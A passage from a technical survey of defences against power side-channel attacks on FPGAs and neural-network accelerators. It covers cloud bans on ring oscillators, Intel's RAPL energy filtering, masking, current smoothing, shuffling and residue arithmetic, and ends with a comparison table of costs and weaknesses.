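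According to La and colleagues, providers are wary of self-oscillating circuits because a customer can use them as sensors, cause errors in other circuits or crash the chip. A large array can in theory raise power use from a few watts to more than a kilowatt within nanoseconds, too fast for any monitor to react. In their experiments on F1, crashed machines were unavailable for periods ranging from about one hour to more than 200 hours. Providers are therefore safer rejecting these circuits before they run.

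The check is based on a circuit's structure, regardless of its purpose. In a 2019 thread on AWS's support forum, a customer asked how to get past the check because a component they had to integrate contained ring oscillators. An AWS employee replied that the company prohibits combinatorial loops. The error message includes instructions for acknowledging an intentional loop and proceeding, but this did not change AWS's answer. In a later thread, AWS told another customer that F1 did not allow their loop, even though it would never close during operation.

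The active fence, SHIELD and AIAShield therefore can't run on F2 in their published form. Morid Ahmadi and colleagues argue against such bans because legitimate security circuits, including random number generators and circuits that derive a key from a chip's manufacturing variations, also use ring oscillators. They suggest that cloud providers could offer SHIELD themselves. This seems the most practical option for a shared FPGA, since the provider could place the rings, limit their total power and test them on its own boards. But customers would have to trust the provider to run the defence properly.

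The ban may hurt defenders more than attackers. F1's rules blocked ring oscillators, the usual noise source, but allowed time-to-digital converters, the usual sensor for remote attacks, because they need no loop. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* describes experiments with one on F1. A customer could still waste power with shift registers, which contain no loop but need more area than fast rings to draw the same current. The provider's power limits would still apply to any such generator.

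Checks for known circuit patterns also miss some harmful designs. *Remote and Stealthy Fault Attacks on Virtualized FPGAs* reports that circuits that look harmless can cause critical voltage drops. In *PWNN*, Xu, Meschkov and colleagues (2026) found the same for neural networks that passed the manufacturer's design checks. Banning loops removes the most obvious danger, but a provider also has to limit what a design does while it runs.

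### Whether customers share an FPGA

AWS doesn't offer FPGAs that two customers can use at the same time, though much of the research on remote attacks assumes such sharing. Each F2 chip has one part for AWS's management circuits and another for the developer's design, according to AWS's developer documentation. The smallest F2 machine has a whole FPGA, according to AWS's *Announcing the general availability of Amazon EC2 F2.6xlarge* (2025). For the older F1 service, which AWS scheduled for retirement in December 2025, AWS described the FPGAs as "dedicated to the instance", meaning the rented machine.

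La and colleagues wrote in 2021 that none of the major cloud providers shared an FPGA between customers. They cited documents from eight companies, including Microsoft, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Most of the documents date from 2019, so some of the services may have changed since.

Remote attacks between customers are therefore mainly a laboratory scenario. Etim and colleagues built their October 2026 attack on a small board with two simulated customers, slowed the convolution and amplified the power signal. Such experiments show what could happen if providers began to share chips between customers, but they don't demonstrate a theft from a current AWS customer. Etim and colleagues suggest exploring hardware noise injection in future work.

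An attacker might still get a sensor onto the chip without renting part of it. Companies often buy ready-made circuit blocks for their designs, and a dishonest supplier could hide a sensor in one. La and colleagues consider designs sold on Amazon's marketplace as a similar route for crashing machines. Even separate FPGAs can share a power supply, though a signal that reaches another board would be much weaker.

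### Intel's noisy energy readings

Intel uses a related defence in its processors, but adds the noise to the reported energy readings instead of the power supply. These readings come from counters called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), which update about once a millisecond and which software uses to manage power and heat. In 2020, researchers led by Moritz Lipp published an attack called PLATYPUS that used these counters. Tarara explains in *RAPL, SGX and energy filtering* that the attack could reveal which instructions a processor was running and information about the layout of memory in SGX, a protected area meant to be safe even from the computer's administrator.

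Intel's *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting* describes a two-part response. A change to Linux stopped ordinary programs from reading the counters. This doesn't protect SGX from an administrator, so Intel also began to filter the readings whenever SGX is enabled. The first filter, in 2020, replaced the measured energy with an estimate based on the processor's activity. Over one second, the estimate could differ from the measurement by up to 50%.

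A 2021 revision of the filter adds random noise and changes how often the reported value updates. In Intel's example, a program uses 169 joules with one set of data and 171 joules with another. With the filter on, the reading may fall anywhere between 165 and 185 joules in either case. The errors typically have a standard deviation below 2% for readings one second apart, and 5–15% for readings a tenth of a second apart. In 2024, Intel revised the filter again for its newer server processors, so that the noise grows with the processor's power use.

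These figures imply that averaging can recover small differences. If the errors in successive readings were independent, an interval ten times as long would reduce them by a factor of √10, from 5–15% to 1.6–4.7%. The reported figure of under 2% suggests that the errors sometimes shrink faster, perhaps because energy missing from one reading appears in the next. A filter that keeps long-term readings accurate has to preserve the average, which an attacker can also use.

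For a rough estimate based on Intel's example, suppose the filter adds an independent random error, spread evenly over 20 joules, to the true energy of each run. The standard deviation of the error is then about 5.8 joules. At the confidence level used for CPA earlier, telling 169 joules from 171 would take about 230 runs of each. If the readings really had the same distribution for both sets of data, averaging would reveal no difference, but the counter also could not be used to compare their energy use.

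For a neural network on such a processor, the filter would hide brief events much better than long ones. If two phases of a computation each last a second and differ by 10% in power, one reading of each would usually be enough to tell them apart. Most layers run for much less than a second, so an attacker would need to repeat the computation many times.

Adding noise to reported power readings avoids most of the problems of ring oscillators. It draws no extra current, so it can't overheat the chip or make a multiplier miss its deadline. Intel could add it to existing processors through a software-like update, and the maker of an AI accelerator that reports its own power use could do something similar. The main drawback is that the readings become less accurate for people who use RAPL to measure how much energy software consumes.

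The filter protects only against attackers who read the counter. A shunt resistor or an electromagnetic probe still picks up the same signal, and Intel notes that physical probing is several orders of magnitude faster than the counter. The processor still uses the unfiltered value to control its own speed. This keeps performance unchanged, but if the data affect power and power affects speed, an attacker might learn something from how long a computation takes.

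## Noise beside masking, shuffling and current smoothing

How well noise from ring oscillators protects a chip depends on the chip's other defenses. On a chip with no others, the number of traces that CPA needs grows in proportion to the noise's variance. If the circuit is also masked, the number can grow with the square of the variance or faster. If another circuit first smooths the chip's current, much less noise can give the same protection.

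### Masking with two shares

To hide a single secret bit s, a masked circuit draws a random bit r and works with two shares, r and s ⊕ r, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose each share that equals 1 adds one unit of power. If s is 0, the shares are both 0 or both 1, so the circuit uses 0 or 2 units. If s is 1, exactly one share is 1, so the circuit always uses 1 unit. The average is 1 unit in both cases, so an attacker using ordinary CPA learns nothing about s, however many traces they collect.

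The variance of the power still depends on the secret s. It is 1 when s is 0 and 0 when s is 1. An attacker can exploit this with a second-order attack, which subtracts the average from every measurement, squares what is left and analyses the squares, but squaring also magnifies the noise.

Call the noise variance σ². Without masking, the attacker compares two averages, which takes about 2 · z² · σ² traces for each value of the bit. With two shares, they compare two variances, which takes about 4 · z² · σ⁴ once the noise is much larger than the signal. At the confidence level used earlier for CPA (z = 3.719), this gives:

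| Noise variance | Traces per value, no masking | Traces per value, two shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 280 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 2,800 | 550,000 |

If the noise variance σ² rises tenfold, the attacker needs about 10 times as many traces without masking and about 100 times as many with two shares. With d shares, the number of traces needed grows roughly as (σ²)^d.

This greatly reduces how many rings must be added to an oscillator array. Once the noise dominates, making an attack need a further 100 times as many traces takes 10 times as many independently switched rings with two shares, instead of 100 times as many without masking. If one random number controls the whole array, it takes about 3 times as many rings instead of 10.

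### What the proofs guarantee

The first proof, from 1999, is restated in Prouff and Rivain's *Masking against Side-Channel Attacks*. It shows that an attacker who sees d noisy shares of one bit needs at least about σ^d traces, times a factor that depends on the desired chance of success, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With two shares, ten times the noise variance therefore raises this minimum only tenfold. The proof covers stored shares but not a circuit that computes with them. Prouff and Rivain extended it to a whole masked cipher, assuming that the circuit has a component that renews the random shares without leaking anything.

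Duc, Faust and Standaert, in *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete*, turned such results into an estimate of the number of traces:

N ≈ c / MI^d

where MI is the information that one trace reveals about one share and c is a small constant. When the signal is weak, MI is proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, which gives the growth of (σ²)^d. Their theorem proved only the slower growth of σ^d. They conjectured the faster one because it matched their simulated attacks. In *A Nearly Tight Proof of Duc et al.'s Conjectured Security Bound* (2022), Masure, Rioul and Standaert came close to proving the conjecture, and Ito, Ueno and Homma reached the same result independently.

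Masking depends on two conditions. First, there must be enough noise. In simulations by Duc and colleagues, masking reached its full effect once the signal-to-noise ratio of each share was below about 0.1. Second, the shares must leak independently of each other. Real circuits often violate this condition, for example when one share overwrites another in a register, or when signals that arrive at slightly different times briefly combine the shares inside a gate.

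Duc and colleagues simulated a masking flaw by adding to the power a small term that depended on both shares. As they raised the noise, the flaw came to dominate, and the number of traces needed for the attack eventually grew only in proportion to the noise variance. More noise therefore still makes the attack harder, but it doesn't repair faulty masking, which no longer multiplies the effect of the noise.

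The noise can also break the second condition. Suppose a circuit processes the two shares one after the other while the oscillators hold a constant level R. The attacker measures r + R and then (s ⊕ r) + R. Subtracting one from the other removes R and leaves 0 if s is 0, or ±1 if s is 1. The oscillator noise benefits from masking only if its level changes between the two shares, which may be only a few clock cycles apart.

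### Masked neural networks

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2019) describes the first masked neural network accelerator, built for a binary network that classifies MNIST digits. The circuit splits each pixel a into the shares r and a − r and runs them through the same tree of adders, one after the other. CPA succeeded with about 200 traces when the random number generator was switched off, which removes the masking, but failed with 100,000 when it was on.

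A second-order attack on the same masked circuit succeeded with about 3,700 traces, probably because there was too little noise. Dubey and colleagues chose a quiet board and amplified the signal. By Mangard's formula, an attack that takes 200 traces implies a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.15, which is above the range in which masking works best. In theory, with ten times the noise variance, the second-order attack would take about 370,000 traces, while the attack on the unmasked circuit would take only about 2,000. No published experiment has combined ring oscillators with a masked neural network to check this.

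The design also has a flaw of the kind Duc and colleagues describe. Masked arithmetic in cryptography usually wraps around at a fixed limit, but this design uses ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative number. A bright pixel, above 128, makes a − r positive 75% of the time, so the sign reveals something about the pixel. Dubey and colleagues protected the sign with balanced logic, which uses gates designed to draw the same power for a 0 as for a 1. A statistical test could still distinguish positive from negative after 40,000 traces. Ten times the noise variance would raise that number only tenfold, to 400,000, and a further tenfold increase in variance would leave the sign by far the weakest point.

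The same group removed the problem in *BoMaNet* (2020) by masking every operation at the bit level. In a leakage test with 2 million traces, t stayed below 4.5 except at the start, when the circuit loads pixels that the attacker may already know. The weights did not cause that leak. The group found no second-order leak in the complete design with a million traces, but found an obvious one with 500,000 traces when it tested 32 copies of one masked gate at a slow clock rate.

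BoMaNet uses 9,833 LUTs, compared with 1,833 for the unmasked version, but takes only 3.5% more clock cycles. A masked addition takes about 100 cycles, so the circuit avoids waiting by working on 101 neurons in rotation. Storing their partial sums accounts for about two-thirds of the added LUTs. The group later reduced the overhead. In *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-channel Attacks*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2022) report an area-delay product 4.7 to 5.4 times that of the unmasked circuit, depending on the type of adder. Another design, ModuloNET, lets the network's sums wrap around at 2^15, so they have no sign to leak. According to Dubey and Aysu, it needs 10,644 LUTs and flip-flops in total, compared with 17,457 for BoMaNet, and runs at nearly the same speed.

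Their most flexible version attaches a masked accelerator to a small processor, so a programmer can choose the network in software. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, in *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, attacked a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. CPA found the right weights after about 6,000 traces when the network was unmasked, but failed with a million when it was masked. A leakage test with a million traces in each group again found a leak only while the input was loading. Masking roughly doubled the running time, from 4,997 to 10,150 cycles. The complete system uses 4,797 LUTs and 3,981 flip-flops, but the paper gives no area for an unmasked system, so the area that masking adds is unknown. The group also had a version manufactured as a chip, but it arrived too late for Dubey and Aysu to report measurements from it.

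Those million-trace results are all for first-order attacks. A second-order attack might not need many more traces. If its trace count grows with the square of the first-order count, a rise in the first-order count from 200 to 6,000 would raise the second-order count from 3,700 to about 3.3 million. The two designs and boards differ, so this is only a guess at the order of magnitude. A network of this size takes about a millisecond per run at the 10 MHz clock rate used, so an attacker who has the device could run it several million times.

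A more basic limit is that these circuits mask the pixels and intermediate results but not the weights. CPA can't exploit this because it needs a value that changes from run to run, but an attacker could profile a similar device loaded with known weights. Dubey and Aysu acknowledge that their proofs don't cover this attack. Against it, extra noise would raise the number of traces needed only in proportion to the noise variance, as if there were no masking.

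### Why the architecture stays visible

Masking randomises the numbers in a computation but leaves the order, type and duration of the operations unchanged. In the averaged power traces of the processor-based design, the two hidden layers appear as two distinct bands. The bands are higher with masking on because the random number generators and the second set of calculations draw extra power. Dubey and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the architecture.

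A noise schedule like AIAShield's, which protects the architecture, repeats in every run, so it adds no random noise for masking to amplify. To protect the weights as well, an owner would need a second, random source of noise.

Oscillators can also interfere with masking, which needs a steady supply of unpredictable bits. Mahmoud and Stojilović showed that a very large array of oscillators can bias random number generators on the same chip. A designer who combines noise with masking should therefore test the generator while the oscillators run at full strength.

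### Smoothing the current before adding noise

Noise works better if the signal is weaker to begin with. A current-smoothing circuit sits between the power supply and the protected circuit, draws a nearly constant current, and drains off whatever the circuit doesn't use. Suppose it shrinks every fluctuation by a factor A, and the oscillators are on the supply side, where it doesn't affect them. CPA then needs more traces by a factor of

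1 + A² · Var(R) / Var(T)

where Var(R) is the variance of the added noise and Var(T) that of the measurement without smoothing. Noise with a tenth of the standard deviation of the original measurement raises the trace count by only 1% when there is no smoothing. After 100-fold smoothing, the same noise raises it 101-fold.

The position of the oscillators is essential because a smoothing circuit in front of them would weaken their noise along with the signal, and the ratio between the two would stay the same.

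Das, Maity and colleagues proposed combining noise with current smoothing in *High Efficiency Power Side-Channel Attack Immunity using Noise Injection in Attenuated Signature Domain* (2017). Their voltage regulator, built as a 130-nanometre test chip, reduces the visible fluctuations of an AES circuit 400-fold. In their evaluation of the whole system, the key was still safe after 50,000 encryptions, and the extra power was a tenth of what noise alone would need. The saving is much smaller than 400-fold, presumably because the regulator also wastes power. In 2020, the group reported an AES chip with more than 350-fold smoothing that withstood an attack with a billion traces. A successor in 2021 used ring oscillators to drain the excess current.

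These results are all for AES, and a neural network's current is harder to smooth. A cipher repeats similar rounds, so its average power is steady, whereas an accelerator's average power changes from layer to layer. The smoothing circuit must either constantly draw enough for the busiest layer or adjust its current to each layer, which reveals where the layers begin. Smoothing also hides the signal only from measurements on the supply side. An electromagnetic probe above the multipliers, or a voltage sensor that shares their local supply, could pick up the signal before it is smoothed. The smoothing circuit is also analogue, so a designer can build it into a custom chip but not into an off-the-shelf FPGA.

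### Shuffling the operations

Shuffling randomizes the order of a network's calculations in every run. A neuron's weighted sum is the same in any order, but the attacker no longer knows which weight the chip is using at a given moment. As with the cipher program that Tillich and Herbst attacked, spreading an operation over n moments makes CPA need n² times as many traces. If the attacker adds up the power over all n moments, it needs only about n times as many, which is still a large increase for a neuron with 784 inputs.

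The BLACKJACK design does the shuffling with a small circuit inside a processor. Ganesan and colleagues recovered every weight of their test network from 100 traces without shuffling. With it, correlation power analysis (CPA) produced a wrong weight each time, and the correct weight consistently had a lower correlation. A network built from the recovered weights was 11.7% accurate, compared with 92.9% for the original. The shuffling hardware adds less than 5% to area, delay and power.

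However, the processor in this experiment had no shuffling circuit. Ganesan and colleagues calculated the shuffled orders in advance and loaded them before recording each trace. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a random order, but can't detect leaks from the circuit that would produce it.

The usual way to shuffle, the Fisher–Yates algorithm, goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one from those that remain. To keep the choice within range, the program divides a random number by the count of remaining items and uses the remainder. That division can leak, and an attacker who learns the remainders can reconstruct the order and undo the shuffling. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) proposes masking the division, which adds some overhead to a defence that otherwise has little.

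*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) recommends shuffling for accelerators that perform fewer than 15 calculations at the same time. It suggests that above this threshold, simultaneous multiplications with different weights produce enough noise to limit power analysis, and further defences make sense mainly against local electromagnetic probes. The threshold seems optimistic as a general rule, because the binary network that Dubey and Aysu attacked with 45,000 traces adds up 784 pixels in parallel.

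The effects of noise and shuffling multiply. If shuffling makes an attack 100 times harder, and fast, independent noise makes it 10 times harder, together they make it about 1,000 times harder. If the network is also masked, noise and shuffling both reduce what each share reveals, and masking amplifies that reduction. Dubey and colleagues found that shuffling impeded a straightforward second-order attack on their masked network. None of this hides the architecture, because shuffling a layer's multiplications doesn't change how many there are.

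### Arithmetic with remainders

A residue number system represents a number by its remainders after division by several fixed numbers, called moduli. With moduli of 1,023, 1,024 and 1,025, the number 5,000 becomes 908, 904 and 900. A circuit can add and multiply the three remainders separately, then convert the results back to an ordinary number. Engineers have used the system for speed. Morshedzadeh, Hajimohammadali and Jahanian (2025), in *Defending CNNs Against Power Side-channel Attacks*, used it to protect the first layer of LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for recognising digits.

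CPA needed 20,000 traces against the ordinary binary version. Against the new version, it needed 60,000 for the channel with modulus 1,024 and failed with 150,000 for the other two channels. This is the basis for the abstract's claim of up to a threefold improvement. But an attacker can choose the easiest target, the output after conversion back to binary, where 40,000 traces were enough, so the network's real gain in this experiment is twofold. In theory, adding independent noise only as strong as the original fluctuations would also double the number of traces needed.

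That gain required 53% more LUTs and 34% more flip-flops. Morshedzadeh and colleagues report running the experiments on an FPGA but don't name the board, the clock rate or the measuring equipment, and they show the correlation peak for just one weight. Their leakage test also gave a misleading pass. With 20,000 traces, t stayed well below 4.5, which they take as evidence of "robust resistance", although their own attack succeeded with twice as many traces.

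The method's weakness is its lack of randomness. The same number always gives the same remainders, and the remainder after division by 1,024 is the number's last ten binary digits. An attacker who predicts power consumption from the remainders instead of the original numbers could do better than the published attack. Modular arithmetic is more useful as a basis for masking, as in ModuloNET, where random shares provide the protection.

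### The methods side by side

The experiments in this table used different chips, measuring equipment and attacks, so each trace count can be compared only with the baseline in the same row. Even without protection, an attack that takes 200 traces on one circuit can take 45,000 on another.

| Method | Target protected | Tested trace count | Cost | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor-driven noise (SHIELD) | RSA key on an FPGA | Reported 166-fold increase; leakage test failed at about 200 | Up to 58% more power, about 30% more area | Does not prevent differential power analysis |
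| Noise computed in advance (AIAShield) | Architecture of networks on NVDLA | Attack reads a single trace; no count applies | 10.1% more LUTs | No effect on CPA; no reported test against retraining on protected traces |
| Masking with balanced logic (*MaskedNet*) | Weights of a binary network | Baseline 200; first-order attack failed at 100,000, second-order succeeded at 3,700 | 2.7 times the LUTs, 2.3 times the cycles | Sign of the shares leaks; too little noise |
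| Masking of every bit (*BoMaNet*) | Weights of a binary network | Leakage test with 2 million found a leak only at the input | 5.4 times the LUTs, 3.5% more cycles | Second-order leak in isolated gates |
| Masked accelerator with processor (Dubey and colleagues) | Weights of a binary network | Baseline 6,000; CPA failed at 1 million | About twice the cycles; area increase not reported | Layers visible; weights open to profiled attacks |
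| Smoothing, then noise (Das and colleagues, 2017) | AES key | Key safe after 50,000 | A tenth of the extra power of noise alone | Measurement behind the smoothing circuit |
| Shuffling (Ganesan and colleagues) | Weights on a small processor | Baseline 100; CPA chose wrong weights | Under 5% in area, delay and power | Generating the order can leak; attacker can add up all positions |
| Residue numbers (Morshedzadeh and colleagues) | First-layer weights of LeNet-5 | Baseline 20,000; CPA succeeded at 40,000 | 53% more LUTs, 34% more flip-flops | No randomness; output after conversion is easiest to attack |
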